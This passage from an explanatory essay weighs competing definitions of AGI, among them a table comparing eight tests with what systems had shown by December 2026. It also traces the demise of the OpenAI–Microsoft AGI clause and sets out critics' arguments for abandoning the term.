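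The amount of training matters for some purposes and not others. It matters for Chollet's measure, which takes prior knowledge and experience into account. Chen and colleagues think a general intelligence might learn efficiently, but they don't make efficiency part of the definition. An employer choosing between two advisers would also care more about what they can do now than about how long they spent at school. But if the advisers will face situations unlike anything in their training, how quickly they learn from little data matters too.

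### Machines without bodies

Yann LeCun has often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and that AI systems lag far behind people and animals in dealing with the physical world. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require physical ability. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. But Hawking became ill as an adult, so his example shows that someone can remain intelligent after losing the ability to move, not that a mind could come to understand physical things well without ever having handled any.

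Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on progress in hardware. DeepMind's levels also cover only non-physical tasks. But AGI Society includes physical tests in its list of proposals, among them Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's house. Astra's strong results are in software, on screens and in mathematics, so they leave LeCun's objection largely unanswered. That objection is decisive only if AGI must include physical skill. OpenAI's charter, read literally, makes such skill important, because nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable work.

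### What each definition implies

The table compares eight definitions or tests with what the best systems had shown by December 2026.

| Definition or test | What it requires | What the best systems show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, through language | They can attempt almost anything a user can describe | Arrived by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | The breadth and depth of an individual person | Expert results in many fields, with weaker judgement | Arrived |
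| Nvidia | Top-tier scores on professional and standardised tests | High scores on hard expert tests, though Huang cited none | Probably arrived |
| DeepMind's "Competent" general level | The median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Very strong where software can check answers, but no agreed list of tasks | Depends on the list |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, with little evidence on physical work | Not shown |
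| Hendrycks and colleagues | A full score in ten domains | 57% for GPT-5, and no published total for Astra | Not reached by GPT-5, unknown for Astra |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Shown for small grid games | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | None by Marcus's count in September, with progress on perhaps two | Not met so far |

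Verdicts on whether AGI has arrived are most favourable under definitions that require a wide range of abilities or good answers to set questions, and least favourable under those that require a system to do whole jobs, keep what it has learned or learn as efficiently as a person. A better model could change some of these verdicts, but no test score could settle the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, because Agüera y Arcas judges the range of what a model can do and Bach judges how it came to do it.

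Even if everyone adopted one definition of AGI, people would still disagree about some facts. Chen and colleagues think success on many demanding tests is good evidence of flexible ability, while Marcus thinks it often isn't. More trials like the shop in San Francisco, with newer models and human shopkeepers for comparison, would help settle this disagreement.

### The end of the AGI clause

The definition of AGI once had legal consequences because a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license its "pre-AGI technologies". The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and gave Microsoft one to dispute it.

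The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too loose to settle such a dispute. According to press reports, the $100 billion test mentioned in section 2 came from a 2023 agreement, and the sum was the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The test therefore measured profit rather than cognitive ability. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

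Microsoft and OpenAI changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes this wording to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Brockman's remark about the agreement in September (section 2) also implies this. Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights.

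### Whether to keep the word

Some critics would rather drop the term than argue about whether AGI has arrived. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that people define it to suit their financial interests, and that it helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Huang's post fits this pattern, since his company sells the chips. But a financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at least gave reasons that anyone can examine.

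Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers replace AGI as the field's guiding goal with more specific goals, because the term creates an illusion of agreement about what they are trying to build. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued the same year that AGI isn't a useful milestone, because an announcement that it had been reached wouldn't help businesses or governments decide what to do. AI's economic effects depend on how people adopt it, which takes time. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than expected. A government can respond to either finding without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

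*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues' question more than their argument. It notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The two terms raise different expectations. Many people would agree that a language model has some general intelligence, but would expect a machine called AGI to be able to replace them at work.

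Defenders of the term "AGI" can reply that a vague term can still be meaningful. No particular minute separates day from night, but noon is day and midnight is night. Similarly, Deep Blue isn't AGI on any definition in the table, and a machine that met all eight would be AGI by any reasonable standard. However, "day" is vague along a single scale, whereas "AGI" combines several. In this way it is more like "fit", which can mean able to run a marathon, able to lift heavy weights or rarely ill. The word "fit" is still useful, but two doctors who disagree about whether a patient is fit should first check whether they mean the same thing. Likewise, anyone who says that AGI has or hasn't arrived should specify what they mean by it.
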